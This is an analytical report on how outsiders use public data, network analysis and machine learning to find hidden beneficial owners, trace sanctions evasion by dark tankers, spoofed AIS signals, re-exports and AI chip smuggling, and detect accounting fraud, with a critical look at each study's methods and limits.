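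Bingham, who proved that no method based only on the network can identify an owner who has no links in it, also measured how much of ICIJ's data involves a few firms. The top 1 per cent of intermediaries, about 256 firms, account for 62.7 per cent of the links between intermediaries and the companies they set up. A single address links about 37,000 points in the network. A nominee as busy as Montoya stands out, but most individual nominees appear only once or twice, and a cousin who signs for one company is about as hard to notice as the owner.

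ICIJ has files from a limited number of providers, so these figures may partly reflect whose files leaked. An address used by many companies may also serve mostly lawful ones, so a common detail is more useful when unrelated companies are unlikely to share it.

### One email domain

In 2017 the Russian weekly Sobesednik noticed that several non-profits founded by friends of Vladimir Putin used email addresses ending in llcinvest.ru. Reporters at the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and the Russian news site Meduza then looked for other organisations that used the domain. OCCRP's *Mysterious Group of Companies Tied to Bank Rossiya Unites Billions of Dollars* and Meduza's *The LLC Invest connection* (2022) both report a total of 86 companies and non-profits with at least $4.5 billion in assets.

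Those assets included a palace on the Black Sea, a ski resort and a villa on the Gulf of Finland, all of which earlier investigations had linked to Putin. On paper they belonged to different people. Putin's old friend Arkady Rotenberg has said the palace is his, and the villa belongs to the son of another friend.

The reporters identified only 24 of the 86 organisations from email addresses in public records. They identified another 19 from IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. Another 34 were parents or subsidiaries of companies in the group, and other research added nine. The reporters left out two more companies, which had almost $12 billion in assets, because they had not found the director using an llcinvest.ru address. Including them would have more than tripled the $4.5 billion. Kharon, a commercial research firm, later described a network of hundreds, but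 it counted people and properties as well as companies. It also found more than 20 companies with the same telephone number.

The domain was good evidence of a connection because outsiders apparently could not get an address on it. Moskomsvyaz, the IT company that hosted it, has close links to Bank Rossiya, a lender known as "Putin's bank". When a reporter called posing as a customer, an employee said the company did not take private clients.

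The companies might only have shared an email provider, but the reporters had better evidence. A source gave them a large cache of metadata from Moskomsvyaz's email system, which showed that people at apparently unrelated companies discussed common business. In one case, the managers of a non-profit for "Russian aviation traditions" arranged the import of a €1.2 million boat owned by a company they had no connection to on paper.

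None of this shows that Putin owns the assets, and the Kremlin said he had no link to them. OCCRP could not establish whether the companies formed an informal holding structure or only shared their technical systems. The director of four of the companies told a reporter that he just signed papers and did not know who owned them.

An outsider with a register that included email addresses could look for similar groups without machine learning. A simple program could count the companies using each domain, ignoring public email services. The results would also include many accountants and ordinary corporate groups, so somebody would have to decide which domains were worth investigating. Sobesednik's reporters had a reason to look at this domain because they already knew who had founded the non-profits.

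### Learning what an agent looks like

A program can also search for intermediaries without such a clue if it has examples of known ones. The Netherlands is a good place to try this because firms that provide directors for their clients' companies need a licence from the central bank, which publishes a list of the holders. Garcia-Bernardo, Witteman and Vlaanderen (2021), in *Uncovering the Size of the Illegal Corporate Service Provider Industry*, used the licensed firms to estimate how many others were doing the same work illegally.

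The researchers started with 1.9 million companies and their directors, and kept the 36,543 directors who held at least three posts. Of these, 909 were licensed firms or people who worked for them. They described each director with 48 indicators, such as how many companies the director managed, how many companies shared the same address, and whether the owners were abroad. For each of the 909, a program then found the 100 directors with the most similar indicators. It flagged any director who appeared on at least three of these lists, which gave 2,944 candidates without a licence.

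The team checked 100 randomly chosen candidates against websites, LinkedIn profiles, court cases and other sources. They judged that 11 per cent were very likely to be providing directors illegally, which implies about 330 among all the candidates. To see how many the program had missed, they trained a different model, which flagged 3,677 more directors. Only one in a hundred of those they checked looked illegal. Allowing for the small sample, they estimated that the first program had missed about 61.

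Adding the two results gives an estimate of 402 illegal providers, with a 95 per cent interval from 212 to 668. They make up about 31 per cent of all providers and manage 19 per cent of provider-managed companies. If the estimate includes providers with only one or two companies, the illegal share of providers rises to between 38 and 51 per cent.

A precision of 11 per cent was enough because the researchers wanted to miss as few providers as possible and could correct for false alarms by checking a sample. They calculated that they would have had to check about 1,100 random directors to get an equally good estimate. An outsider looking for a story could use the same method with a stricter threshold.

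The 402 reflect the researchers' judgement, not a ruling by a court or regulator, and the researchers could not decide about roughly a fifth of the candidates. The method also finds only providers who behave like licensed ones. The researchers point out that a provider could register companies at many addresses and use a different front person for each. The illegal providers they found were already smaller, averaging 7.9 companies per director against 19.7 for the licensed ones. An intermediary that wants to avoid detection can give up some of the savings from reusing addresses and directors.

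### Deleting the busiest firms

If many clients depend on the same few firms, governments might do more damage by sanctioning those firms than by sanctioning the clients one at a time. Chang, Harrington and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on ICIJ's database in *Complex Systems of Secrecy*. They linked 79,458 clients from Russia, China, Hong Kong and the United States to the intermediaries that had set up their companies. For each place, they deleted the three busiest intermediaries one by one and measured what was left of the network.

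The Russian and Chinese networks collapsed after losing one or two firms, while the American and Hong Kong networks changed much less. One measure, which the researchers call redundancy, is based on the number of pairs of clients who are still connected, directly or through others. If a firm serves half of a connected group of 100 clients, deleting it can leave 50 clients connected but only about a quarter of the original pairs.

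This result depends heavily on how the simulation treats the clients of a deleted firm. Clients with no other intermediary are removed from the network too, and because clients had an average of only 1.036 intermediaries, that means nearly all of the firm's clients. The simulation therefore mainly measures the top firms' share of the business. It does not test whether their clients could go elsewhere, because clients in the simulation cannot hire another firm.

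Chang and colleagues argue that rich Russians could not easily replace their wealth managers. Almost anyone can file the paperwork for a shell company, but a wealth manager has rarer skills and knows the client's secrets, and rich Russians tend to choose one on the recommendation of family and friends. This argument comes from earlier interviews and fieldwork, not from the network data. ICIJ's label "intermediary" covers any firm that helped set up an offshore company, so some of the firms deleted from the network may have been easy to replace.

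The researchers also searched the database for 41 sanctioned Russians. They found 26 by approximate name matching, and needed only 124 points to connect them all. Markom Management, a small London firm, had 369 clients and links to six of the 26. The Bermuda office of the law firm Appleby had 72,316 clients and links to two. This supports the idea that sanctioned Russians favour small firms, although the comparison covers only 14 firms.

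The figure of 124 is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers joined separate clusters by the shortest path, and short paths tend to run through points with many connections. In Russia Matters' *To Truly Pressure Russia's Oligarchs, the West Should Target Their Wealth Managers*, Chang gives the example of an address in the British Virgin Islands, possibly just a busy agent's office, that connects Boris Rotenberg with three other businessmen.

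Clients who spread their assets across several places should lose less when one firm closes. In *Secrecy strategies*, Chang, Harrington and Rockmore (2025) scored 65 countries on how widely clients from each one spread their companies and trusts across offshore centres, how often those clients' wealth managers used nominees or bearer instruments, and how many of the centres they used were or had been on an international blacklist. Countries whose clients spread their assets more widely tended to score lower on nominees.

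The researchers then used a machine-learning model to relate these scores to ratings of each country's government. Clients from more corrupt countries tended to spread their assets more widely. Clients hid behind nominees more often where the state might seize their assets, either because citizens had few rights or because the state enforced the law well. Sweden and Germany were among the highest scorers, along with Iran and Belarus. Clients from Peru, Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia kept 70 to 90 per cent of their offshore assets in blacklisted places, compared with about 30 per cent for clients from Russia and China.

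These are correlations among only 65 countries, in data that depends on which firms' records leaked. The paper also contradicts itself by linking wide spreading to both low and high levels of order and security at home. The nominee score describes all the clients of a person's wealth manager, not that person's own arrangements. An outsider might use the results to decide which kinds of firm and offshore centre to check first for clients from a given country, but the results reveal very little about any one person.

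### Countries in the middle

Ownership chains are also concentrated in a few countries. In *Uncovering Offshore Financial Centers*, Garcia-Bernardo, Fichtner and colleagues (2017) followed 71 million ownership links among 98 million companies. They called a country a sink if chains tended to end there, and a conduit if chains tended to pass through it on the way to or from a sink.

Suppose a German factory has revenue of €100 million, a Dutch company owns all of it, and a British Virgin Islands company owns half of the Dutch company. The chain's value is the factory's revenue multiplied by the stakes along the chain, or €50 million. The Netherlands is the conduit and the British Virgin Islands is the sink. To score a country as a sink, the researchers subtract the value that leaves it from the value that enters, divide by the total for all countries, and divide again by the country's share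 of world GDP. A country with 0.1 per cent of world GDP that keeps 1 per cent of the value scores 10, which is their threshold for a sink.

They found 24 sinks, with the British Virgin Islands scoring highest at 5,235. Only five large countries were conduits without also being sinks: the Netherlands, Britain, Switzerland, Singapore and Ireland. They suggest that governments might achieve more by acting against conduits than against sinks, because new low-tax territories keep appearing, while few countries have the tax treaties, courts and reputation that a conduit needs.

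Like the argument about wealth managers, this one depends on how hard the target is to replace. The conduit study did not test what companies would do if a conduit closed. In *The political economy of big data leaks*, Sacco, Arenas and De Domenico (2022) mapped the links between countries in the Panama Papers and expected another haven to take over if something disrupted the British Virgin Islands, but they did not test this either. The conduit study covers companies, not private wealth, so it may not apply to someone like Marta. Its chain values are also based on revenue and do not show how much money moved.

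### What happened when real firms closed

Mossack Fonseca is the best-known case of a large intermediary going out of business. Its clients began to leave after the Panama Papers, and in March 2018 it announced that it would close. The Miami Herald reported that many other offshore providers, including Trident Trust, saw this as a chance to win business. Some clients had already lost touch with their advisers. International Adviser reported that when the firm asked a Swiss wealth manager about one client, he replied that the client had disappeared and he could not find him. The firm did not know who owned most of its companies, so its collapse could not reveal those owners.

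Something similar may have happened more gradually in the Netherlands. As the rules and the cost of supervision increased, the number of licensed providers fell from 192 in October 2013 to 103 in January 2020. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that unlicensed providers took over at least some of the business. Their own estimate of the illegal sector covers a single year, so it cannot show whether the sector grew.

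The strongest evidence for going after intermediaries comes from Liechtenstein. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the US Treasury sanctioned several people and trusts there that it linked to Russians, and threatened to penalise others who kept working for such clients. According to Fakti's *Europe's richest country has a problem with trust funds* (2025), the country's financial regulator told trustees to cut ties with Russian clients, and many resigned. Estimates of how many trusts and foundations the resignations left without managers range from about 475, in Comsure's *Zombie trust crisis due to the impact of US sanctions* (2025), to as many as 800, in Bergt Law's *From Sanctuaries to Stasis*.

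These clients could not simply hire another firm, because the American threat applied to any trustee who might have stepped in. Mossack Fonseca's clients, by contrast, had other agents eager for their business. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) reports that trustees, banks and lawyers now refuse to deal with anyone even remotely connected to a sanctioned person. When a trustee resigns and nobody takes over, no one can sign for the assets.

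The pressure also affected people who were not its targets. Chambers notes that trustees often resigned to satisfy the regulator, not because the client posed a sanctions risk. In May 2025, *Under US pressure, Liechtenstein seeks fix for stranded Russian wealth* (O'Donnell and Hirt, 2025) reported that the government was considering tighter control of the abandoned trusts. Outsiders can identify the firms that serve such clients, but only a government can deter every competing firm from taking those clients.

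## How well can outsiders trace sanctions evasion?

Outsiders have had much more success tracking the goods moved to evade sanctions than naming owners. Evasion requires someone to move something, such as oil, machine tools or computer chips, and outsiders can follow the movement without knowing who is behind it. A trust, by contrast, can hold a fortune for decades without outsiders noticing.

Oil tankers are the best-studied case. Between 2017 and 2023, Western governments at various times restricted oil exports from Iran, Syria, Venezuela and Russia, as well as North Korea's oil imports. Large ships have to broadcast their position by radio using AIS, so a tanker loading in Iran would normally show up on tracking maps. Its crew can switch off the transmitter before reaching the port and switch it back on after leaving. They can also pump the oil into another tanker at sea, so that the ship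 that delivers it has never called at a sanctioned port.

Researchers call tankers that disappear in this way dark ships. "Shadow fleet" usually means the tankers that carry Russian oil outside the Western price cap, and those tankers may leave AIS on. From December 2022, the cap barred Western firms from shipping or insuring Russian crude sold for more than $60 a barrel.

A missing ship-tracking signal is weak evidence of smuggling on its own. *Sea-cret Agents* (Bavikadi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of about 800,000 "dark activity" events a month between 2020 and 2022. There are only a few thousand crude oil tankers, so very few of those events can have involved smuggled crude.

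### Sorting tankers without examples

In *Charting the Uncharted* (2025), Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues tried to identify the dark ships in the world's crude tanker fleet. They used more than 330 million AIS records from 2017 to 2023, covering about 2,160 tankers a year, and divided each ship's records into trips between ports.

A trip gets a suspicion score of 1 if it starts or ends in one of the five sanctioned countries after the sanctions began. For other trips, the program looks for silences longer than 99 per cent of the gaps between that ship's signals. It then calculates how fast the ship would have had to sail to reach the nearest sanctioned port and come back before its signal resumed.

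Suppose a tanker goes silent 150 nautical miles from an Iranian port and reappears at the same spot 60 hours later. The round trip is 300 nautical miles, so visiting the port would have required an average speed of 5 knots. If 20 per cent of the speeds that tankers recorded that year were 5 knots or lower, the silence scores 0.8 (1 − 0.2). If the ship had reappeared after 20 hours, it would have needed to average 15 knots. Few tankers sail that fast, so the score would be close to zero. The score measures how easily the ship could have visited the port, so a long silence near Iran gets a high score even if the ship was only drifting.

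The program looks for transfers at sea in a similar way. When two ships are silent at the same time, it extends a straight line from each ship's last position in the direction it was heading. If the lines cross, it calculates how fast each ship would have had to sail to meet there halfway through the time both were silent, then reach the place where its signal came back. Ships turn and drift, so the program will miss some meetings and report some that never happened.

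It also checks each trip for low speeds, uneven speeds and detours. A trip that touched no sanctioned port scores 1 if both its silences and its movements look suspicious, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

Each ship gets five numbers for the year: its average trip score, the share of its trips spent idle, its age, the size of its operator's fleet, and a risk ranking for the country whose flag it flies. Most classification programs learn from examples that people have already labelled, but no reliable list of dark and innocent ships existed, because dark ships hide and the commercial firms that label them do not explain their methods.

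The researchers therefore used K-means clustering, which needs no labels. It places two centre points at random among the ships and assigns each ship to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its ships and reassigns the ships, repeating these two steps until no ship changes group. The researchers called the more suspicious group "dark".

A ship is not supposed to be placed in that group just for calling lawfully at a Russian port. *The (Un)Intended Consequences of Oil Sanctions Through the Dark Shipping*, an earlier account of the method by Bai, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, gives the example of the *Sino Star*. The ship called at St Petersburg in early 2023 but kept to the price cap, and there was no evidence that it had deceived anyone.

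### How many of the 555 were dark?

The program classified an average of 555 tankers a year as dark, about a quarter of the fleet. The researchers tested it on 25 tankers that shipping-data firms and reporters had named as suspicious, covering 42 combinations of ship and year. It had flagged 35 of the 42, a recall of 83 per cent. In two of the seven misses, the ship had sent no AIS data that year. A simpler version that used only age, operator and flag caught 23 of the 42, so the trip data helped considerably.

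This test does not measure precision, because it included no ships known to be innocent. With the same recall of 83 per cent, about 500 of the 555 would be correct if there were really 600 dark tankers, a precision of 90 per cent. If there were only 300, about 250 would be correct, a precision of 45 per cent.

Some of the tankers classed as dark may be false alarms. The dark share of the fleet was highest in 2017, at 29.7 per cent, before the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and before the oil sanctions on Venezuela and Russia began. It fell to 23.7 per cent by 2023. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the many new, ordinary tankers that joined the fleet. But three of the five numbers the program uses describe the ship and its operator rather than what the ship did, so the program may partly be separating old tankers with obscure flags from modern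 ones. K-means would also have produced two groups even if no tanker had broken a sanction.

The researchers bought satellite images to check selected cases. One shows the tanker *Roma*, which the program had flagged, loading at Kharg Island in Iran on 20 August 2022 with its AIS off. Others show pairs of flagged ships side by side while neither was transmitting AIS. The images confirm that the program found some real evaders, but a few chosen cases cannot give an error rate for all the flagged ships.

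The program could also have missed tankers that hid by sending no AIS signals. About 700 crude tankers a year sent none, according to the shipping-data firm Lloyd's List Intelligence. Some were laid up or out of service and others were probably hiding, but the program could not assess any of them because it had no trips to score.

### How much oil did they carry?

To estimate the volume, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues counted the trips that dark ships made from Iran, Syria, Venezuela and Russia, and assumed that every ship was full. That gave 9.3 million tonnes of crude a month in the July 2025 version of the paper, up from 7.8 million for the same years in a February 2025 version. The total includes voyages on which a ship labelled dark never went silent, so it may be more than these ships carried in secret.

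The July version describes the 9.3 million tonnes as nearly half of the world's seaborne crude exports and also as 7 per cent of all crude exports, which can't both be true. If 9.3 million tonnes is 7 per cent of all exports, the total is about 133 million tonnes a month. According to the paper, more than three-quarters of the crude trade goes by sea, so seaborne exports would be at least 100 million tonnes a month, and the dark ships' share of them at most about 9 per cent.

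The share looks even smaller when measured against figures from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. Its *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) puts all seaborne trade in 2024 at 12,720 million tonnes, up 2.2 per cent from 2023. Crude oil made up 18 per cent of the 2023 total, according to UNCTAD, which works out at about 187 million tonnes a month. On that basis, the dark ships carried about 5 per cent of seaborne crude.

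If 9.3 million tonnes were nearly half of the world's seaborne crude trade, that trade would total about 20 million tonnes a month. The seaborne figures came from UN Comtrade, a database of trade statistics that governments submit, and probably covered only the trade that governments had recorded as travelling by sea. The figures also fell by nearly 50 per cent in January 2023, which would have been a historic oil shock if actual shipments had fallen that much. *Watching Trade from Space* (Jung, 2026) still repeats the claim, as about two-fifths of recorded seaborne crude.

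The destinations the method identified are doubtful too. India became one of the largest buyers of Russian crude after 2022, but the method did not find it to be a major importer. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest that India bought the oil through countries such as Egypt, which their method would miss because it counts only direct shipments. Another possibility is that many of the ships sailing to India were not in the dark group.

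### Looking for the ships from space

Radar satellites can detect ships at night and through cloud, even when the ships aren't broadcasting their positions. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) describes a neural network that finds ships in radar images and estimates their size. Outsiders can compare its results with AIS tracking data to look for ships that appear only in the images. A radar image shows roughly how big a ship is, but usually not its name.

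Jung estimated the trade of whole ports using free radar images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites. He compared each image of a port with the next one and added up the differences, which cancels out the buildings and leaves the ships and containers that moved. A model then estimated trade from these changes, night-time lights and facts about each port. He trained it on American ports and tested it on 113 European ones, where its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the official figures (1 would be a perfect ranking).

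The model can usually tell a very large port from a small one. It ranked two ports correctly 88 per cent of the time when one handled more than 20 times as many tonnes as the other. When the two were within a factor of 1.6, it was right 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. It also cannot estimate tonnes in a country that has no official figures to calibrate it against.

Jung then compared the radar estimates for Russian ports with an AIS-based record from the International Monetary Fund. The gap was steady before the invasion of Ukraine. After February 2022, the radar estimate roughly doubled relative to the AIS record at Baltic and Black Sea ports, but the gap hardly changed in the Far East. When he randomly shuffled the labels of eastern and western ports, a difference this large between the two groups appeared in about 4 to 6 per cent of cases, depending on which AIS measure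 he used.

Jung attributes the gap to tankers that switched off AIS. That is plausible, but electronic interference in the Black Sea also makes innocent ships appear to be elsewhere, which could remove them from an AIS count of port calls.

Radar satellites do not watch the whole ocean continuously, so it helps to know where to look. Bavikadi and colleagues learned rules from past voyages, such as what ships tend to do after a sharp turn or near a port, and used them to mark the areas where a ship was most likely to go next. They tested this in the Black Sea by hiding the later part of recorded voyages. Their method found nearly all the hidden routes while searching less than half the area that other machine-learning methods needed. But all the test ships had kept transmitting, and a captain who has gone silent on purpose may well avoid the usual routes.

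### From silence to false positions

Insurers and ports now treat a long gap in a ship's AIS signal as a warning sign, and tankers need both. A crew can avoid the gap by broadcasting a false position, which may fool analysts who follow the ship by satellite but not people who see it in person.

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for false positions in AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. A ship's AIS normally takes its position from GPS, so a false position can have two causes. Someone on shore or in the air may transmit a fake GPS signal stronger than the real one, which misleads every ship in the area, or the crew may falsify their own ship's AIS.

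The researchers began by looking for movements that no ship could make. Their program predicts each ship's next position by assuming that the ship keeps its speed and heading, then compares the prediction with the next report. It flags the report if the ship is more than 5 kilometres from the predicted position, travelling faster than 60 knots, or on land. A single bad reading may be a glitch, so the program records an episode only if at least 70 per cent of the readings in a 30-minute window are flagged. It found 17,936 episodes, involving 2,663 vessels.

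Next, the program looked for places where many ships' reported positions went wrong. It drew a line from the last good position before each episode to the first good one after it, then grouped the points where different ships' lines crossed into 31 hotspots. The researchers had outside reports of interference for 13 of them and found strong patterns in another nine, such as many ships moving in near-perfect circles. The evidence for the remaining nine was weaker.

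The ships in a typical hotspot flew the flags of 30 countries, so they are unlikely to have coordinated a deception. One of them was a cruise ship, the *Astoria Grande*, which appeared to circle off the Russian resort of Sochi. In 22 busy ports with no reported interference, the program typically raised false alarms for fewer than one vessel in a thousand. In the Red Sea, it found false tracks along a single latitude. Five months later, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground after appearing to follow the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place.

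A ship that reports a false position is more suspicious when nearby ships report normal ones. The tanker *Hyperion*, which the United States, the European Union and Britain sanctioned in 2025 for carrying Russian oil, appeared to be on land near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normal positions. Raymaker and colleagues compared ships like this with Western sanctions lists and concluded that between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships were probably faking their own positions.

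The range is wide because the higher figure comes from a much looser test, which counts a ship after a single impossible reading. Before the researchers cleaned the data, 36 per cent of all vessels had at least one reading more than 5 kilometres off, so the 215 probably include many ships with ordinary faults.

The lower figure probably misses some deliberate fakes. If a tanker loading in Iran reports that it is drifting off Oman, the jump to the false position is impossible, but each later report is consistent with the one before. The program may therefore detect only a momentary error, far shorter than the 30 minutes it needs. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the tanker *Blazers*, whose signal showed it drifting off Angola for a long time in September 2023. A satellite image of the reported position can test this, because the sea there should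 be empty if the position is false.

False identities also make ships harder to trace. Each AIS transmitter has a number that normally changes when the ship changes flag, and some ships were using the numbers of sanctioned ships. An outsider who sees a sanctioned ship's number on the map therefore cannot always tell whether it comes from that ship or another one.

### Goods that leave but do not arrive

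Machine tools and electronics have no transmitters, so outsiders trace them through trade statistics. Every shipment between two countries should appear twice, as one country's export and the other's import. Suppose EU countries report selling €100 million of restricted machinery to Kyrgyzstan, and Kyrgyzstan reports buying €30 million from them. Some of the missing €70 million of machinery may have gone to Russia.

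A gap can have innocent causes: the two customs offices may classify the goods differently, or a shipment may leave in December and arrive in January. Freight and insurance cannot explain a large shortfall in the import figure, because importers usually include them in the value, which should make the import figure higher than the export figure.

In 2023 the Financial Times made this comparison for goods with possible military uses that the EU recorded as exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It found that only about half of the roughly $2 billion in goods had reached those countries. All three belong to a customs union with Russia, so trucks bound for them can unload in Russia on the way.

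The comparison finds nothing if the goods do arrive and a local trader then sends them on to Russia. To detect this, economists look for sudden increases in trade. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) found that Western exports to the Caucasus and Central Asia rose sharply after the 2022 sanctions. Some of the rise could have had other causes, such as the many Russians who moved to the region that year. But exports of sanctioned goods rose more than exports of other goods, which is hard to explain without re-export to Russia. The extra trade was still much smaller than the fall in direct exports to Russia.

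These studies do not identify the traders, and Jung points out that none of the records used in such work even lists the Russian port. To find a company, an outsider needs individual customs records. The importer listed there may be a trading company set up a few months earlier, and the outsider then continues the search in a company registry.

### AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, although it has changed several times which chips the rules cover. A box of chips worth millions of dollars fits in a car, and a smuggler can send it through several countries. Outsiders have mostly found the chips after they reached China.

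In January 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought restricted chips made by the American company Nvidia. Its reporters found the purchases in public tender documents, which named the buyers and the local suppliers. Most of the suppliers were little known, and the documents did not show how they had obtained the chips.

A gap between where goods are billed and where they are shipped can wrongly suggest large-scale smuggling. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed 18 per cent of its sales to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2 per cent there. Nvidia says international customers use Singapore offices to handle their invoices. This is common practice, so the gap alone does not show that any chips went to China.

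Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Their report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, was written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Reporters have occasionally found the people behind a front company. The United States restricted sales to Sugon, a Chinese maker of supercomputers, in 2019. The New York Times reported in August 2024 that former Sugon executives had founded Nettrix, which became one of China's largest makers of AI servers. Nettrix was not under the same restrictions, so it could deal with American suppliers. The US government added it to its list of restricted companies in March 2025. The reporters could connect the two companies because the executives' careers at Sugon were public.

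Prosecutors can trace more than outsiders can because they can obtain bank records and search warehouses. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accused others in the same investigation of replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, which nobody could have discovered from trade statistics.

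### Who owns the tanker?

A ship is easier to follow than a box of chips because it keeps the same identification number for life, even if its name, flag and owner change. Equasis, a free public database, lists the registered owner and the manager under that number. If Marta bought an old tanker through Larch, an outsider could find Larch in a few minutes. The rest of the search would be the same as for her London flat, except that many tankers belong to companies that own nothing else, so there is no second ship to compare.

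The introduction to *When Oil Sanctions Meet Dark Shipping*, a Kleinman Center podcast episode on this research, describes the shadow fleet's ownership as opaque and its registrations as shifting. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues call the *Roma* "anonymously owned" because they could not say who owned it, even with a year of its movements and a photograph of it loading in Iran.

None of the tanker studies identified a beneficial owner or was designed to. Their programs use the size of an operator's fleet or a ship's movements, neither of which reveals the person who profits. The sanctioned ships that Raymaker and colleagues found were already on government lists. The trade studies did not name any owners either. Of the cases here, only the Nettrix investigation led outsiders from a restricted company to the people running its apparent successor, but it established who founded the successor,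 not who owns it.

Finding the ship can be enough to cause its owner trouble. Governments can sanction a tanker by its hull number without knowing who owns it, as they have done with many ships that carry Russian oil. Insurers and ports can then refuse it even if it changes its name. To freeze the owner's other property under the 50 percent rule, somebody must first connect the ship's company to a sanctioned person. The manager who hires the crew and arranges the insurance may be a better lead to that person than the ship's track, much as a sanctioned oligarch's wealth manager may be easier to find than his trusts.

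## How well can outsiders detect fraud from published data?

A ship's movements can show that it evaded sanctions, but fraud is harder to detect because the fraudster often writes the published record. A company that invents sales, for example, also publishes the accounts that report them. Outsiders have searched for fraud in company accounts, public spending data and cryptocurrency payments. Programs can narrow the search, but most of the cases they flag are either innocent or impossible to settle without private documents.

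### Learning from enforcement cases

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, often issues an enforcement release when it acts against a company for falsifying its accounts. Researchers treat these releases as a list of known frauds. In 2020 Yang Bao, Bin Ke and three colleagues used them to train a fraud-detection model, published in the *Journal of Accounting Research*. They explained on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) that they used only figures from financial statements so that anyone could apply the model cheaply to any listed company.

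The standard model at the time, from 2011, used seven indicators that accounting theory linked to fraud, such as changes in unpaid customer bills. Bao and colleagues instead trained their program to find patterns in 28 raw items, including inventories, debt and the share price.

Frauds are rare in this data. Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, counts 146,045 company-years (one company's accounts for one year). The SEC's releases cover 964 of them, or 0.7 per cent. A program could be right 99.3 per cent of the time by calling every company honest.

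To avoid this, Bao and colleagues used RUSBoost, which builds thousands of small decision trees one after another. For each tree, it keeps the known frauds and draws only a small random sample of the other company-years. It also gives more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. It then combines the predictions of all the trees by vote.

The researchers trained the model on accounts from 1991 to 2001 and used it to rank every company's accounts for 2003. They flagged the top 1 per cent, about 60 companies, and counted how many the SEC later acted against. They repeated this for each year to 2008, adding training data each time. The model found 16 frauds in the six years, a precision of 4.5 per cent, while the older model found nine.

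### The same fraud in training and in the test

A fraud often lasts several years, so the same fraudulent company can appear in both the training and test data. The model may then learn to recognise that company rather than the signs of fraud. To address this, Bao and colleagues report that when a fraud ran through both periods, they relabelled its training years as honest.

Walker, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, found that the researchers had not done this for every fraud. If a company's data had a gap in the middle of a fraud, they gave the years before and after the gap different case numbers, so the program treated them as unrelated cases. The case of the car-parts maker Delphi, for example, covered 2000 to 2004. Its early years stayed in the training data as examples of fraud, and its later years counted as successes in the test.

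Only 17 of the 413 cases had two case numbers, but they accounted for 10 of the 16 frauds the model found. When Walker restored the original numbers and ran the same code, the model found nine frauds, only one of them after 2005. Its precision was 2.5 per cent, slightly below the older model's 2.6 per cent.

The researchers first defended their results in *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"* (2021). In 2022 they published a correction that attributed the problem to a coding error. *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* (Gow, 2022) gives the corrected figures. The new model found 10 frauds and the older one found eight, but the new model scored 13 per cent lower on a measure that gives more credit for frauds ranked near the top of the list.

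The newer model's AUC, which reflects the whole ranking, was about 8 per cent higher than the older model's, but the two models did about equally well at the top of the list. The higher AUC is therefore of little use to an outsider who can investigate only those cases.

Even the corrected test probably overstates the model's performance. Bao and colleagues left a two-year gap between training and testing because the SEC needs time to uncover a fraud. According to Gow, an earlier version of their paper put the average delay before a release at five years. The SEC did not publish its Delphi case until 2006, so nobody ranking companies in 2003 could have used it as a training example.

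The labels can also miss frauds, because the SEC may never discover a fraud or may not issue a release about it. Gow could not find a release directed at Enron, an energy company notorious for its false accounts. Bao and colleagues ended their test period in 2008 because the SEC pursued fewer accounting cases after that. Some of the companies counted as false alarms may therefore have committed fraud that the SEC missed.

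Newer models also use the text of annual reports. Bhattacharya and Mickovic (2024), in *Accounting Fraud Detection Using Contextual Language Learning*, trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on the section where managers discuss the year's results. BERT found three times as many fraudulent company-years as an earlier model that used only figures, when both flagged the same number of companies.

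Companies reuse much of their wording from year to year, so a text model could also learn to recognise a company. Today's large language models are hard to test on old cases because their training data includes accounts of events such as Enron's collapse, so a correct answer may come from memory. A fairer test would use frauds that came to light after the model's training ended.

### What a flag is worth

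Suppose a model much better than any of these screens 10,000 companies, 1 per cent of which are committing fraud. It catches 70 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the honest companies.

| | Companies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 100 | 70 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 565 |

Of the 565 companies the model flags, 70 are fraudulent, a precision of about 12 per cent. Precision is low because honest companies outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1, so even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate produces 495 false alarms. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, the model would have to cut that rate to 0.7 per cent.

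A regulator could check this list by asking all 565 companies for bank statements and comparing them with the accounts. An outsider can reread the published accounts that produced the flags, or look for customers and former employees willing to talk. If one reporter spent a month on each company, the list would take 47 years, and many cases would still be unresolved.

An investor has an easier decision because she doesn't have to prove anything. If she avoids all 565 companies, she escapes 70 per cent of the frauds and gives up 5 per cent of the honest companies. Those mistakes do little harm because nobody has accused the honest companies in public.

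For a reporter, a second source of evidence helps more than a slightly better model. If a second test were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's, only about 49 frauds and 25 honest companies would fail both, for a precision of about 66 per cent. But two models that use the same accounts will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second test has to use something else, such as a visit to the company's warehouse.

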